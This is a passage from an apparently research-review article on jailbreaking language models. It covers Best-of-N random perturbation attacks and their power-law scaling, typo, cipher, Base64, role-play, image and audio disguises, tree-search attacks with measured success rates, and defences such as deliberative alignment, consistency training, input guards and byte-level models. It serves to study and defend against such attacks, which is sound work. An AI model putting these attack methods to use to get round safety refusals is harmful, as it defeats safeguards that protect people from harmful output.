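where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41.2% after 100 text attempts and 62.7% after 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.887 to 0.467, or by a factor of 0.53. Another tenfold increase should shrink it by the same factor again, to 0.246, which corresponds to a success rate of 78.2%. The observed rate after 10,000 attempts was 78.0%.

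The researchers used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast results for the full number, and their forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

This kind of curve is called a power law, which is odd here. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that the failure chance for individual requests does shrink exponentially. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some are so much harder than others.

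Four imaginary requests are enough to show this. Suppose that their chances per attempt are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Attempts | 10% request | 1% request | 0.1% request | 0.01% request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Within about two rows, each request goes from nearly safe to nearly certain to be jailbroken, but the average rises slowly because harder requests remain. From 10 to 1,000 attempts, the average fits the formula with *b* at roughly 0.3. In the last row it rises faster than that because attacks on the hardest request are starting to succeed and no harder requests are left to hold the average down.

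The same thing happens with a continuous spread. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts would be

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of requests with a tiny chance *p* is proportional to p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with success rising faster than a power law. Every request on that model fell within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no supply of nearly impossible ones to slow the average down.

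The curve is therefore little help in explaining why any single attempt works. Models follow the same law when they retry mathematics problems, even without an attack. To find out what the perturbations do, researchers have to remove them.

### Trying again without the noise

Chat models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each run under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The model's decision varied on 32% of the prompts, for example from refusing to partly complying, even though the wording stayed the same.

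To separate the effect of perturbation from that of repeated sampling, Hughes and colleagues compared 500 perturbed attempts at each request with 500 plain ones at the normal temperature of 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, perturbed text succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times as many as plain text, which must have succeeded on about 7%. Across the three text models they highlight, perturbation multiplied the success rate by 3.5 to 22. In audio, it raised the rate threefold on GPT-4o and nearly fivefold on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful responses to plain pictures of the text in 500 attempts.

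At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks the likeliest token, so repeating a plain request gains almost nothing. The researchers confirmed this for every text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Perturbed requests still worked. After 10,000 text attempts, their success rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For some models, then, changing the input can replace nearly all the randomness that sampling normally provides.

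The researchers also re-sent the prompts that had worked, 100 times each for text. At temperature 1, these drew another harmful answer only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The researchers conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness in the system rather than discovering reliable attacks.

That describes the average prompt fairly, but 30% is also surprisingly high. Nearly half of the text successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 100 attempts, which suggests an average chance per attempt of around 1% or less for those requests. Yet when the researchers repeated the prompts that had worked on that model, they worked again 46% of the time. The repeat rate should have been much lower if all scrambled versions of a request were about equally effective, so some versions must be far more effective than others.

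Nobody has worked out what makes these perturbations effective. Hughes and colleagues showed models lists of successful and failed text prompts, and the models could not describe a difference. That test would probably miss a pattern in the tokens, such as whether the successful prompts broke up a particular word.

The audio experiments looked harder for patterns and found very few:

- Of 480 random combinations of audio settings, none broke more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. A manual search for better combinations reached only 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.
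- There was no visible link between the settings that worked and the subject of the request.
- Successful recordings on Gemini 1.5 Flash worked again 14.6% of the time. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" cut this to 2.5%.
- Recreating a recording with the same settings cut it to 9.7%, although the new file sounded identical. The speed-changing software is slightly random, so more than half of the individual sound values had changed.

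An attack that depends on such tiny details seems to work because small, meaningless differences anywhere in the input can occasionally change whether the model refuses or answers. It is hard to explain as a code that safety training missed.

### Two kinds of luck

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, turned this picture into a formula borrowed from the physics of glass. In a trap model, a particle sits in a valley and escapes when random jostling carries it over a barrier. Here, the valley is refusal, and the chance that one answer is harmful is

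p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

The first barrier, α, is fixed for each request, however the attacker perturbs it. The second, η, is drawn anew for each perturbed version, and *T* is the temperature. With α at 2 and *T* at 1, a version with an η of 3 succeeds on 0.7% of attempts, while one with an η of 0.5 succeeds on 8.2%. The formula therefore separates randomness in the choice of version from randomness in the model's answer, which fits the finding that some versions work far more often than others.

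Five numbers describe how the two barriers vary across a set of requests. They imply that the requests' chances of success are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution has fewer nearly impossible requests than a true power law needs. The exponent should therefore keep rising as attempts accumulate, and forecasts that assume a fixed exponent should underestimate the attacker's success.

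Feng and colleagues had assumed a fixed exponent. They described the chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, which makes the share of unbroken requests fall as a power of *N*. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method of assuming that any request unbroken after 100 attempts will never be broken. But for random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini, it predicted success rates of 89% and 83% when the actual rates were 93% and 89%. Both predictions were too low, as Biroli's model implies.

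Biroli compared the two laws on a pair of Qwen models, using up to 100 perturbed versions of each request to predict the outcome after 10,000. The trap model's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the fixed-exponent law's estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and nearly 2 on the larger. The trap model also did better with different judges and on requests left out of the fitting.

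So the model works for forecasting, at least for open-weight models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the only sizes covered by the test of 10,000 attempts. The absolute rates of harm are unreliable. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers as harmful, but a human audit found that only 14% of the answers it flagged on the smaller model were harmful. A stricter judge flagged 0.3% and was right 79% of the time.

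The physics is harder to assess because any theory with a log-normal spread of chances would predict the same curve for repeated attempts. But one physical prediction passed a separate test. The formula, with α and η fitted at temperature 1 and temperature acting only on η, predicted success at four other temperatures. Its errors were about four to seven times smaller than those of a version in which temperature acted on both barriers.

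Biroli also found signs of the second barrier inside the models. A probe read a model's internal state at the end of a perturbed prompt, before the model had written anything. On held-out data, it explained 69% of the variation in how well different versions of the same request worked. How the model processes the prompt therefore determines a good part of the outcome, before chance affects which words it writes.

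### Twenty-five tries on 17 models

A casual attacker won't make 10,000 attempts. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) allowed only 25 random changes per request. They tested 17 open-weight models on 450 harmful requests at temperature 0, so any difference between attempts came from the changes.

The study compared two kinds of random change. One inserted a single run of random characters at the start, in the middle or at the end of the request. The other edited, added or deleted characters at scattered places. Both affected the same number of characters, about 5% of the request's length. Scattered changes raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on nearly every model and were often about twice as effective as an inserted string.

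Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered changes alter the tokenization of the original words more than a run of junk at the end does. That raises the chance of a token sequence that the model can still interpret but that lies outside its safety training. The pattern fits this tokenizer explanation, because junk at the end leaves every word in its usual tokens. But it also leaves every word correctly spelled, so the pattern would look the same if misspellings were what weakened the model's refusals. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't test prompts with altered tokens and correct spelling.

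The difference between the two kinds of change was much smaller on Mistral and Zephyr, which had no explicit safety training. If broken tokens alone explained the difference, it should have been similar across models. Vega and colleagues wonder whether safety training makes a model more resistant to some kinds of change than others, though Vicuna 7B, which also had no such training, doesn't fit that explanation.

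Results from one of the 17 models give some support to this idea. Its developers had trained a version of Zephyr to resist adversarial suffixes of about 20 tokens. It also resisted random suffixes of that length and somewhat longer, but was less resistant to shorter ones. It refused more harmless requests as the random suffixes got longer, so it had partly learned to refuse messages because they ended in random text.

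When Vega and colleagues turned normal sampling back on, the random changes tended to lower the overall success rate compared with 25 repeats without changes. Only deleting characters still helped, and only on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

This seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found a large advantage for perturbed text at temperature 1. The difference may come from how the two groups counted successes. To limit false alarms, Vega and colleagues counted a request as broken only if the judge flagged more than a certain share of the 25 answers, a threshold they set for each kind of change using human labels. Best-of-N counts a request as broken after one flagged answer. If perturbation works by occasionally producing one very effective version, it will look powerful over 500 attempts when one flagged answer is enough, and weak over 25 attempts when several are needed. The two groups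 also tested mostly different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

### From pictures and sound to bytes

One argument for expecting Best-of-N to work on byte-level models is that it also works on image and audio inputs. Random perturbation succeeded on 25% to 88% of the requests to image models and 59% to 87% of those to audio models. The highest audio figure came from DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3 8B. No text tokenizer split the disguised request in any of these tests, so the attack doesn't need one.

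The argument is sound up to its last step, which assumes that the text attack works for the same reason as the image and audio attacks. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Image models usually split a picture into small square patches, and audio models split sound into short frames. Moving a word by a few pixels changes which patches its letters fall into, a little like a typo changing the tokens in a word. Some audio models also convert speech into discrete tokens. If unusual pieces were the main cause of these jailbreaks, one might expect those models to be the most vulnerable.

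*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs across 12 audio models and suggests the opposite, that discrete audio tokens may preserve more of a text model's safety than continuous sound features do. The evidence is thin. Only three of the models were known to use discrete tokens, and two of those understood speech poorly, so they may have seemed safe because they misheard the requests.

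The perturbations also differ in kind. The text in the pictures was correctly spelled, so the image results show that visual clutter can defeat a refusal, but they don't test the effect of misspelling. The missing control is an image of the scrambled text on a plain background. If it worked as well as the same text typed into the chat, the tokenizer could hardly be responsible.

Weaker safety training for speech may explain part of the audio results. Without any attack, Peng and colleagues got harmful answers to 21.5% of spoken requests and 17.0% of typed ones, averaged over the models they tested. They also report high success for Best-of-N with 600 variants of each recording. It often succeeded even against GPT-4o's audio model and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which both withstood a smaller set of audio edits. But an automatic judge scored these attempts, and its false-alarm rate of 1.7% is enough,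 over 600 attempts, to make almost any model appear jailbroken.

A single audio effect can also help jailbreaks more in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), one kind of reverberation raised success by an average of 16 percentage points for English speech and 34 for Italian across five models. One would expect this difference if safety training covered English best. Both increases were much larger than the maximum of about five points that Hughes and colleagues saw from a single audio change.

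However, thin safety training can't fully explain why the image attacks work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 500 plain pictures of every request, so its refusals did extend to text in images, and they failed only when the pictures became cluttered.

On GPT-4o, 7,200 text attempts broke 87% of the requests and 7,200 image attempts broke 56%. This 31-point gap doesn't reliably measure the tokenizer's contribution. The gap was 44 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only about 4 on Claude 3 Opus, and audio did better than text on both Gemini models. Nobody matched the strength of the noise across media, and GPT-4o received its images at low fidelity, which may have made some of them hard to read. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about safety rest on success rates that aren't comparable, and subtracting an image score from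 a text score would be a clear example.

Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took to jailbreak and compared the rankings between models. Most pairs of text models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, although the models came from different companies with their own tokenizers. Two repeats of the experiment on GPT-4o mini, with different random seeds, gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so changing the model altered the order only somewhat more than rerunning the attack on the same one. A request's difficulty seems to depend much more on what it asks for than on how a particular tokenizer treats its words, though the rankings don't show how high the overall success rate would be without a tokenizer.

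Biroli's experiments are better evidence than the image experiments because they use text. In most of them, Biroli left the request's spelling and tokenization unchanged and added small random numbers to the vectors the model looked up for the tokens. Repeated attempts still succeeded on most requests. Even under the stricter labels, 10,000 attempts failed on no more than 43 of 400 requests, though judging errors will have inflated the attack's success rate. When Biroli scrambled characters instead, the attack had the same statistical structure.

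So a Best-of-N attack on text can work without unfamiliar tokens. Noisy vectors may affect a model the way strange token fragments do, but that wouldn't make the tokenizer the cause, because a byte-level model also turns its input into vectors and would presumably have the same sensitivity. The probe that predicted which versions would succeed was not useful at the input layer and worked best 80% to 95% of the way through the models. Li and colleagues, and Aswal and Jaiswal, also found that misspellings disrupted refusal in the later layers.

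Some of the text attack's success would certainly survive a switch from tokens to bytes, because repeating a plain request involves no unusual input. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain repeats account for about 7 of the 24 percentage points that Best-of-N reached in 500 attempts, so the tokenizer can be responsible for at most the other 17. On the model where perturbation helped most, plain repeats succeeded only about a twentieth as often as the attack, so the tokenizer could account for a much larger share there.

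Those are upper limits, since the remainder also includes the effect of the wrong letters themselves, which a byte-level model would still see. The image results and the noisy vectors don't show how much of the remainder comes from the letters and how much from the tokenizer. Wolf and colleagues' training, which stopped random typos from working on OLMo 2 without a new tokenizer, doesn't show this either, only that a model can learn to cope with both. Separating the two would require testing the same random misspellings on a safety-trained model that reads bytes.

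## What wider safety training achieves with the tokenizer unchanged

If these jailbreaks succeed because safety training never covered disguised requests, developers should be able to stop them by extending that training, even though the tokenizer would still cut Base64 into odd fragments. Extra safety training should achieve little if the fragments themselves prevent refusal.

### Fixed disguises on two Claude models

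Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Each model received every request in six fixed disguises, which did not change in response to its replies: Base64, character ciphers, payload-splitting (cutting the request into parts), a prompt with worked examples, role play, and framing as an encyclopedia article. That made 46,956 attempts on each model.

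For comparison, Franco ran attacks in which another language model, with its refusals removed, wrote the prompts. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model reworded each request once. In tree search, it wrote several versions of each request, a scorer rated the target's replies, and the attacking model developed the promising versions for up to three rounds.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
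| Fixed disguises | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) |
| Tree search | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) |

The scorer flagged likely successes, and five models from five companies then reviewed them. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of the five classified it as harmful. This removes many false alarms, but the true rates may be somewhat higher because the five models did not review harmful answers that the scorer had missed.

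The percentages also count attempts differently. A tree search counts as one attempt even if it sends many prompts for a request, while the six disguises of a request count as six. The disguises together broke at most 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8, which would happen if each of the 80 successes came from a different request. The same calculation gives at most 0.2% for Fable 5. Tree search therefore broke at least 8 times as many requests on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5. These differences are still large, but much smaller than the factors of 50 and 140 that the raw percentages suggest.

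Franco pools the encodings with role play and the other disguises, so there is no separate rate for Base64, but these ceilings limit how high it could be. Even if every success on Opus 4.8 had come from Base64, it would have worked on only 1.0% of the requests. The same is true of any other disguise, so the low average can't include one that worked often.

A Base64 attack succeeded 38% of the time on Claude v1.3 in 2023, but it also asked for the answer in Base64, and encoding only the question did not work. Franco says only that the newer attack encoded the request in Base64. If its prompts let the models answer in English, some of the weakness that safety training appears to have fixed never existed for that form of the attack.

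### Other reasons for the low rates

Franco credits safety training with fixing these weaknesses. That is plausible, but an outside tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter around it blocked the exchange. Fable 5 returned no text on 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came from not replying. Franco doesn't give response rates for the fixed disguises.

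The study also included no harmless requests in the same disguises, so a model that refused everything in Base64 would have scored just as well. Zhu and colleagues' results make such refusals less likely, since Claude Opus 4.6 answered harmless science questions under cipher jailbreaks with little loss of accuracy. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are later models, and the result may not hold for them.

Anthropic may also have changed its tokenizer between 2023 and 2026. A new tokenizer probably wouldn't explain the improvement on Base64, because any tokenizer built from ordinary text would split an encoded string into equally strange fragments.

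So for common encodings, the results count against the idea that unfamiliar tokens are enough to defeat a refusal. They are much weaker evidence about misspellings, for which the tokenizer explanation is strongest. Franco didn't test random typos or retokenization, and tried each disguise only once per request, compared with thousands of attempts in Best-of-N.

The results also do not cover every cipher. Rivasseau (2026) reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that arbitrary ciphers still work on some frontier models.

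Protection can also weaken from one version to the next. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, gave harmful answers to 7.63% of the requests after one persuasive rewording, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. A newer attacking model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Franco did not test Fable 5.1 on the fixed disguises.

### Decoding the request before judging it

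Developers could never finish adding refusals for individual encodings such as Base64, Morse code and leetspeak. Safety training would cover many more encodings if it taught a general habit, such as working out what a message means before deciding whether to answer it.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method along these lines, which the company used for o1 and related reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they reply. Most safety training shows a model good answers and leaves it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches it the rules themselves, in four steps:

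1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and has a model answer a range of requests, reasoning about the policy as it does so. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and keeps the reasoning and the answers.
3. It trains the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy and apply it unprompted.
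4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from another model that can see the policy.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13, the cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably follow in 2023. The user asks how to take untraceable payments and tells o1 to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the letters into English, checks the request against the policy and writes that the user is trying to trick it, and it then refuses the request.

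The ban on printing the decoded message matters because Wei and colleagues suspected that writing out the message helps a model refuse. A model with a chain of thought can write the decoded message there even if the user bans it from the reply. Refusals learned in English could then apply to any code the model decodes, including codes absent from safety training.

Both explanations predict that writing the request out in English should help o1 refuse it, though. The English version is in a form that safety training covered, and it also puts the dangerous words back in their usual tokens. The example therefore shows that a model can refuse an encoded request without a new tokenizer, but not whether the odd tokens or the odd form would have kept it from refusing if it had answered immediately.

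It is also a single example, chosen by OpenAI. The company says that the method gives "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the safety training, but its announcement includes no success rate for encoded requests. The announcement mainly compares o1 with models such as GPT-4o that answer without a long chain of thought, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the policy from the effect of reasoning before answering.

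In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most jailbreaks would fail if a model first worked out what the user was really asking. But Mowshowitz notes that the test jailbreaks targeted models without deliberative alignment training, and expects new ones aimed at the chain of thought.

Smaller models seem to learn safety reasoning less reliably. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by other, mostly stronger models. The trained models still gave some harmful answers, and their internal states were closer to the original model's during those answers than during safe ones. For many of the requests that drew a harmful answer, more than half of the eight sampled answers were safe. None of the three jailbreak benchmarks was specifically about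 encodings, but the result matters for any attack that relies on repeated attempts, because a model that usually answers a request safely may still give a harmful answer on a later try.

### Training on the jailbreaks themselves

A more direct approach is to show the model jailbroken requests during training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in role play, prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the requests that the model refused when plain but answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained the model to respond to each wrapped request with its own refusal of the plain one.

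Wolf and colleagues later used the same idea on retokenized prompts. Irpan and colleagues tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its replies, and compared both methods with more ordinary training. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with chain of thought turned off. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests, while XSTest and the part of WildJailbreak used here contain harmless ones that look suspicious.

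| Training | ClearHarm: attacks that worked | WildGuardTest: attacks that worked | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Match the model's own replies | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Match its activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Prefer its refusal to its harmful answer | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
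| Copy replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on around a thousand examples cut the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from about two thirds to 3%. Several other kinds of training did nearly as well, including copying an older model's replies, so the gain seems to come mainly from including wrapped requests in the training data and only partly from the consistency method. The researchers trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and left the tokenizer and the table of token vectors unchanged.

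But the wrappers named in the paper don't include encodings, and most of them leave the request in normal spelling. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that wider safety training works, but doesn't test it on the disguises in dispute.

It also doesn't show how far the training spreads, because the test attacks mixed jailbreaks from the training with new ones, and the paper reports only the combined rate. The new ones can't have succeeded often unless they were a small part of the mix. If they made up half of the ClearHarm attempts, for instance, at most 5.8% of them could have succeeded. Other evidence is mixed. Wolf and colleagues' training on odd token splits carried over to random typos but not reliably to adversarial suffixes, and Long, Peng and colleagues found no protection even against slight variations of a trained form. Refusals may spread only to closely related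 forms, but nobody has established which forms count as close for a model.

The training made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many more harmless requests. It answered 98.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests before the training and 73.1% after. On Gemma 2 27B, the same method cut successful ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 3.5%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell by less than three percentage points on each test. The harmless sets had only 86 and 105 requests, and these were deliberately difficult, so a typical user would see far fewer wrong refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suspicious-looking harmless requests to the training would fix the problem, but they didn't try it.

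Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already has. If the model answers a harmful request in plain English, the method will train it to answer the disguised version too, so the researchers removed such cases. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites 2026 work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

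### Attacks in combination

Even if safety training covered every known jailbreak, attackers could still combine them. Ten techniques that can each be used or left out make 1,023 combinations, even without changes to the wording.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose training included deliberative alignment. They combined a table contrasting good and bad replies, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own answer. The table alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together 71.4%. They conclude that safety training had taught the model to handle the techniques one at a time but not together, and cite this as support for mismatched generalization.

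The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but the rates match the number of categories in which the attack succeeded: one of seven for the table and five of seven for the full combination. They don't report results for the expert role or the self-rating alone, so it isn't clear that the model resisted each of them. The table and the self-rating together also reached five of seven, so adding the expert role didn't raise the rate.

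They explain the effect as overload, because the extra tasks leave less of the model's reasoning for safety. As with Huang and colleagues' invented codes, the results fit the overload and coverage accounts equally well. None of the three techniques was an encoding, and the better evidence on encodings still comes from *Jailbroken*, in which Base64 worked best in combination with other techniques. Nobody has published the same test on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Tests on those models mostly used the fixed disguises one at a time.

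### Guards that never see the request

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs with a separate guard, but the guard must then be able to interpret disguised prompts too. Wei and colleagues made this point in arguing for safety-capability parity.

One remedy is to recover the hidden text and then screen it. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence for models that accept both text and images. The protected model transcribes any image and restates the request in plain language, and a guard then screens the result. The researchers tested five guards against eleven attacks. Five attacks rewrote the request as set theory, formal logic, a classical language, Base64 or program code, and six drew it in an image.

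Guards that read only text blocked 0% of the requests hidden in images, because the text that reached them was a harmless placeholder. When the requests were transcribed into text, the same guards blocked 67% to 90% of them.

Transcription also led the guards to block more harmless images, though how many more depended heavily on the guard. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the image attacks and 9 points more of the harmless images. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points, so it blocked most of the harmless images too.

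Decoding the text was less useful than transcribing it. WildGuard blocked 92% of the image attacks when given the raw transcript, but only about 69% when given the plain-language restatement. The restatement kept about 40% of the important words in the original request, while the transcript kept 80%, so some of the evidence of harm was lost.

Program code caused a different kind of failure, because the guards could already read it. They blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language but only 43.4% of the same requests written as code. The exception was Llama Guard 3, which blocked 94% in both forms. However, it also blocked 61% of harmless requests written as code, compared with 10% in plain language, so it was reacting partly to the code itself. This is the clearest measurement so far of how crudely extending a guard's coverage to a new form of writing can block much of that form's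 legitimate use along with the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who can choose among all eleven attacks, counting a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded on it. Because different attacks can break different requests, this rate can be far higher than the average for a single attack. With the best guard used alone, the average attack succeeded on about 17% of requests, but at least one of the eleven succeeded on 66%.

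The table below shows results for two of the guards protecting Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In the "both texts" rows, the guard screened both the recovered text and the restated request, and blocked the message if it flagged either.

| Defence | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard, restated request | 68% | 62.3% |
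| WildGuard, both texts | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, restated request | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, both texts | 49% | 35.5% |

The attacker's lowest success rate against any of the guards was 43%, and in that case 83% of the harmless requests were refused. The benchmark uses harmless questions that look dangerous, and the undefended model already refused a quarter of them, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, none of the 30 combinations of guard, model and defence cut the attacker's success rate to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of these requests. Adding a separate defence, which paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote, reduced the attacker's success rate to 30% in one test, but 84% of the harmless requests were still refused.

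The code attack accounts for much of this result. Restating code as prose raised that attack's success from 36% to 52%, and screening both texts lowered it to 32%. With the code attack excluded, restating the request significantly reduces overall success in nine of the ten guard-model pairings, rather than in none. Screening both texts then gives a significant further reduction in only two pairings, rather than eight. Recovery before screening therefore looks much better against attackers who don't use code, but a real attacker has no reason to avoid it.

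These were small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and each rate comes from 100 harmful requests, with a margin of error of eight to ten points. Franco found near-zero rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so at least the most familiar text disguises can fail far more often than this. But Franco tested neither images nor harmless requests, so we can't tell from these two studies whether the stronger models avoid the same trade-off.

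All five guards screened only the request. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a guard on the model's output. Such a guard would screen the harmful answer, which is often in plain English even when the attacker has disguised the question. It would have the same difficulty as the request guards when an attack asks for an encoded answer, as the most effective Base64 attacks of 2023 did.

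## What reading bytes would change

Extending safety training does not change the tokenizer. The opposite experiment would replace the tokenizer with raw bytes, keep the safety training, and repeat the attacks. Nobody appears to have published that experiment or any other jailbreak test on a byte-level model, so a forecast has to rely on how these models process text and how well they read harmless text with noise in it.

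### From bytes to patches

A byte-level model needs only 256 vocabulary entries, one for each possible byte, but its sequences are longer. "I would like to see a doctor." is 8 tokens for GPT-4o and 29 bytes. A standard transformer compares each position with all earlier ones, so the byte version needs about 13 times as many comparisons.

Most recent designs get around this by shortening the sequence inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from 2024, does so with three modules, as *KazByte* (2026) explains:

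1. A small local encoder reads the bytes and combines neighbouring ones into patches, with one vector per patch.
2. A large global model processes the patches. Most of the computation happens here.
3. A small local decoder uses the result to predict the next byte.

Designs differ mainly in where they end a patch. The simplest rule, from the SpaceByte model, ends it at a space or similar character. In *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), patches made this way averaged about 6.3 bytes.

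BLT uses predictability instead. A small extra model guesses each next byte, and BLT measures how unsure the guess is by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all 256 byte values v

H is 0 when the small model assigns all the probability to one byte, about 0.69 when two bytes are equally likely, and about 3.26 when all 26 letters are equally likely. BLT starts a new patch wherever H exceeds a fixed threshold. The first letter of a word is usually much harder to predict than the last few, so patches often begin where words do. Patches average about four bytes, according to *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026).

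*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, which learns its boundaries along with everything else. It compares the model's internal states at two neighbouring bytes:

p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k))

Here *q* and *k* are vectors computed from the two states, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. H-Net places a boundary when *p* is above 0.5, meaning the vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. An extra term in the training loss keeps the average patch near a target length, such as six bytes.

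### Bolmo

Developers of leading models still use tokens, and a byte-level model trained from scratch has to compete with years of work on token models. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Bolmo* by converting existing token models to byte-level ones. They made Bolmo 7B from Olmo 3 7B and Bolmo 1B from OLMo 2 1B, and released the models, code and data.

The conversion keeps the large transformer in the middle and replaces the parts around it with a new encoder, boundary predictor and decoder. In the first stage, the researchers froze the transformer and trained the new parts to reproduce the original model's behaviour. In the second, they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of the amount typically used for pretraining.

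Bolmo 1B averaged 58.2% on its test suite, compared with 58.3% for OLMo 2 1B. Bolmo 7B came close to Olmo 3 on most kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) | Bolmo 7B (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7% | 75.8% |
| Open questions | 72.4% | 70.9% |
| Programming | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| Mathematics | 55.3% | 48.9% |
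| Letters within words | 56.0% | 75.1% |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's remaining deficit to the extra training, which also hurt a version of Olmo 3 that kept its tokenizer. Bolmo's large lead on letter-level tasks comes partly from training examples written for that skill, but Bolmo stayed ahead even after Olmo 3 trained on the same data.

### A tokenizer inside the model

A patch, like a token, is a group of neighbouring characters that the main part of the model handles as a unit. If a typo changes patches the way it changes tokens, reading bytes may help less than expected.

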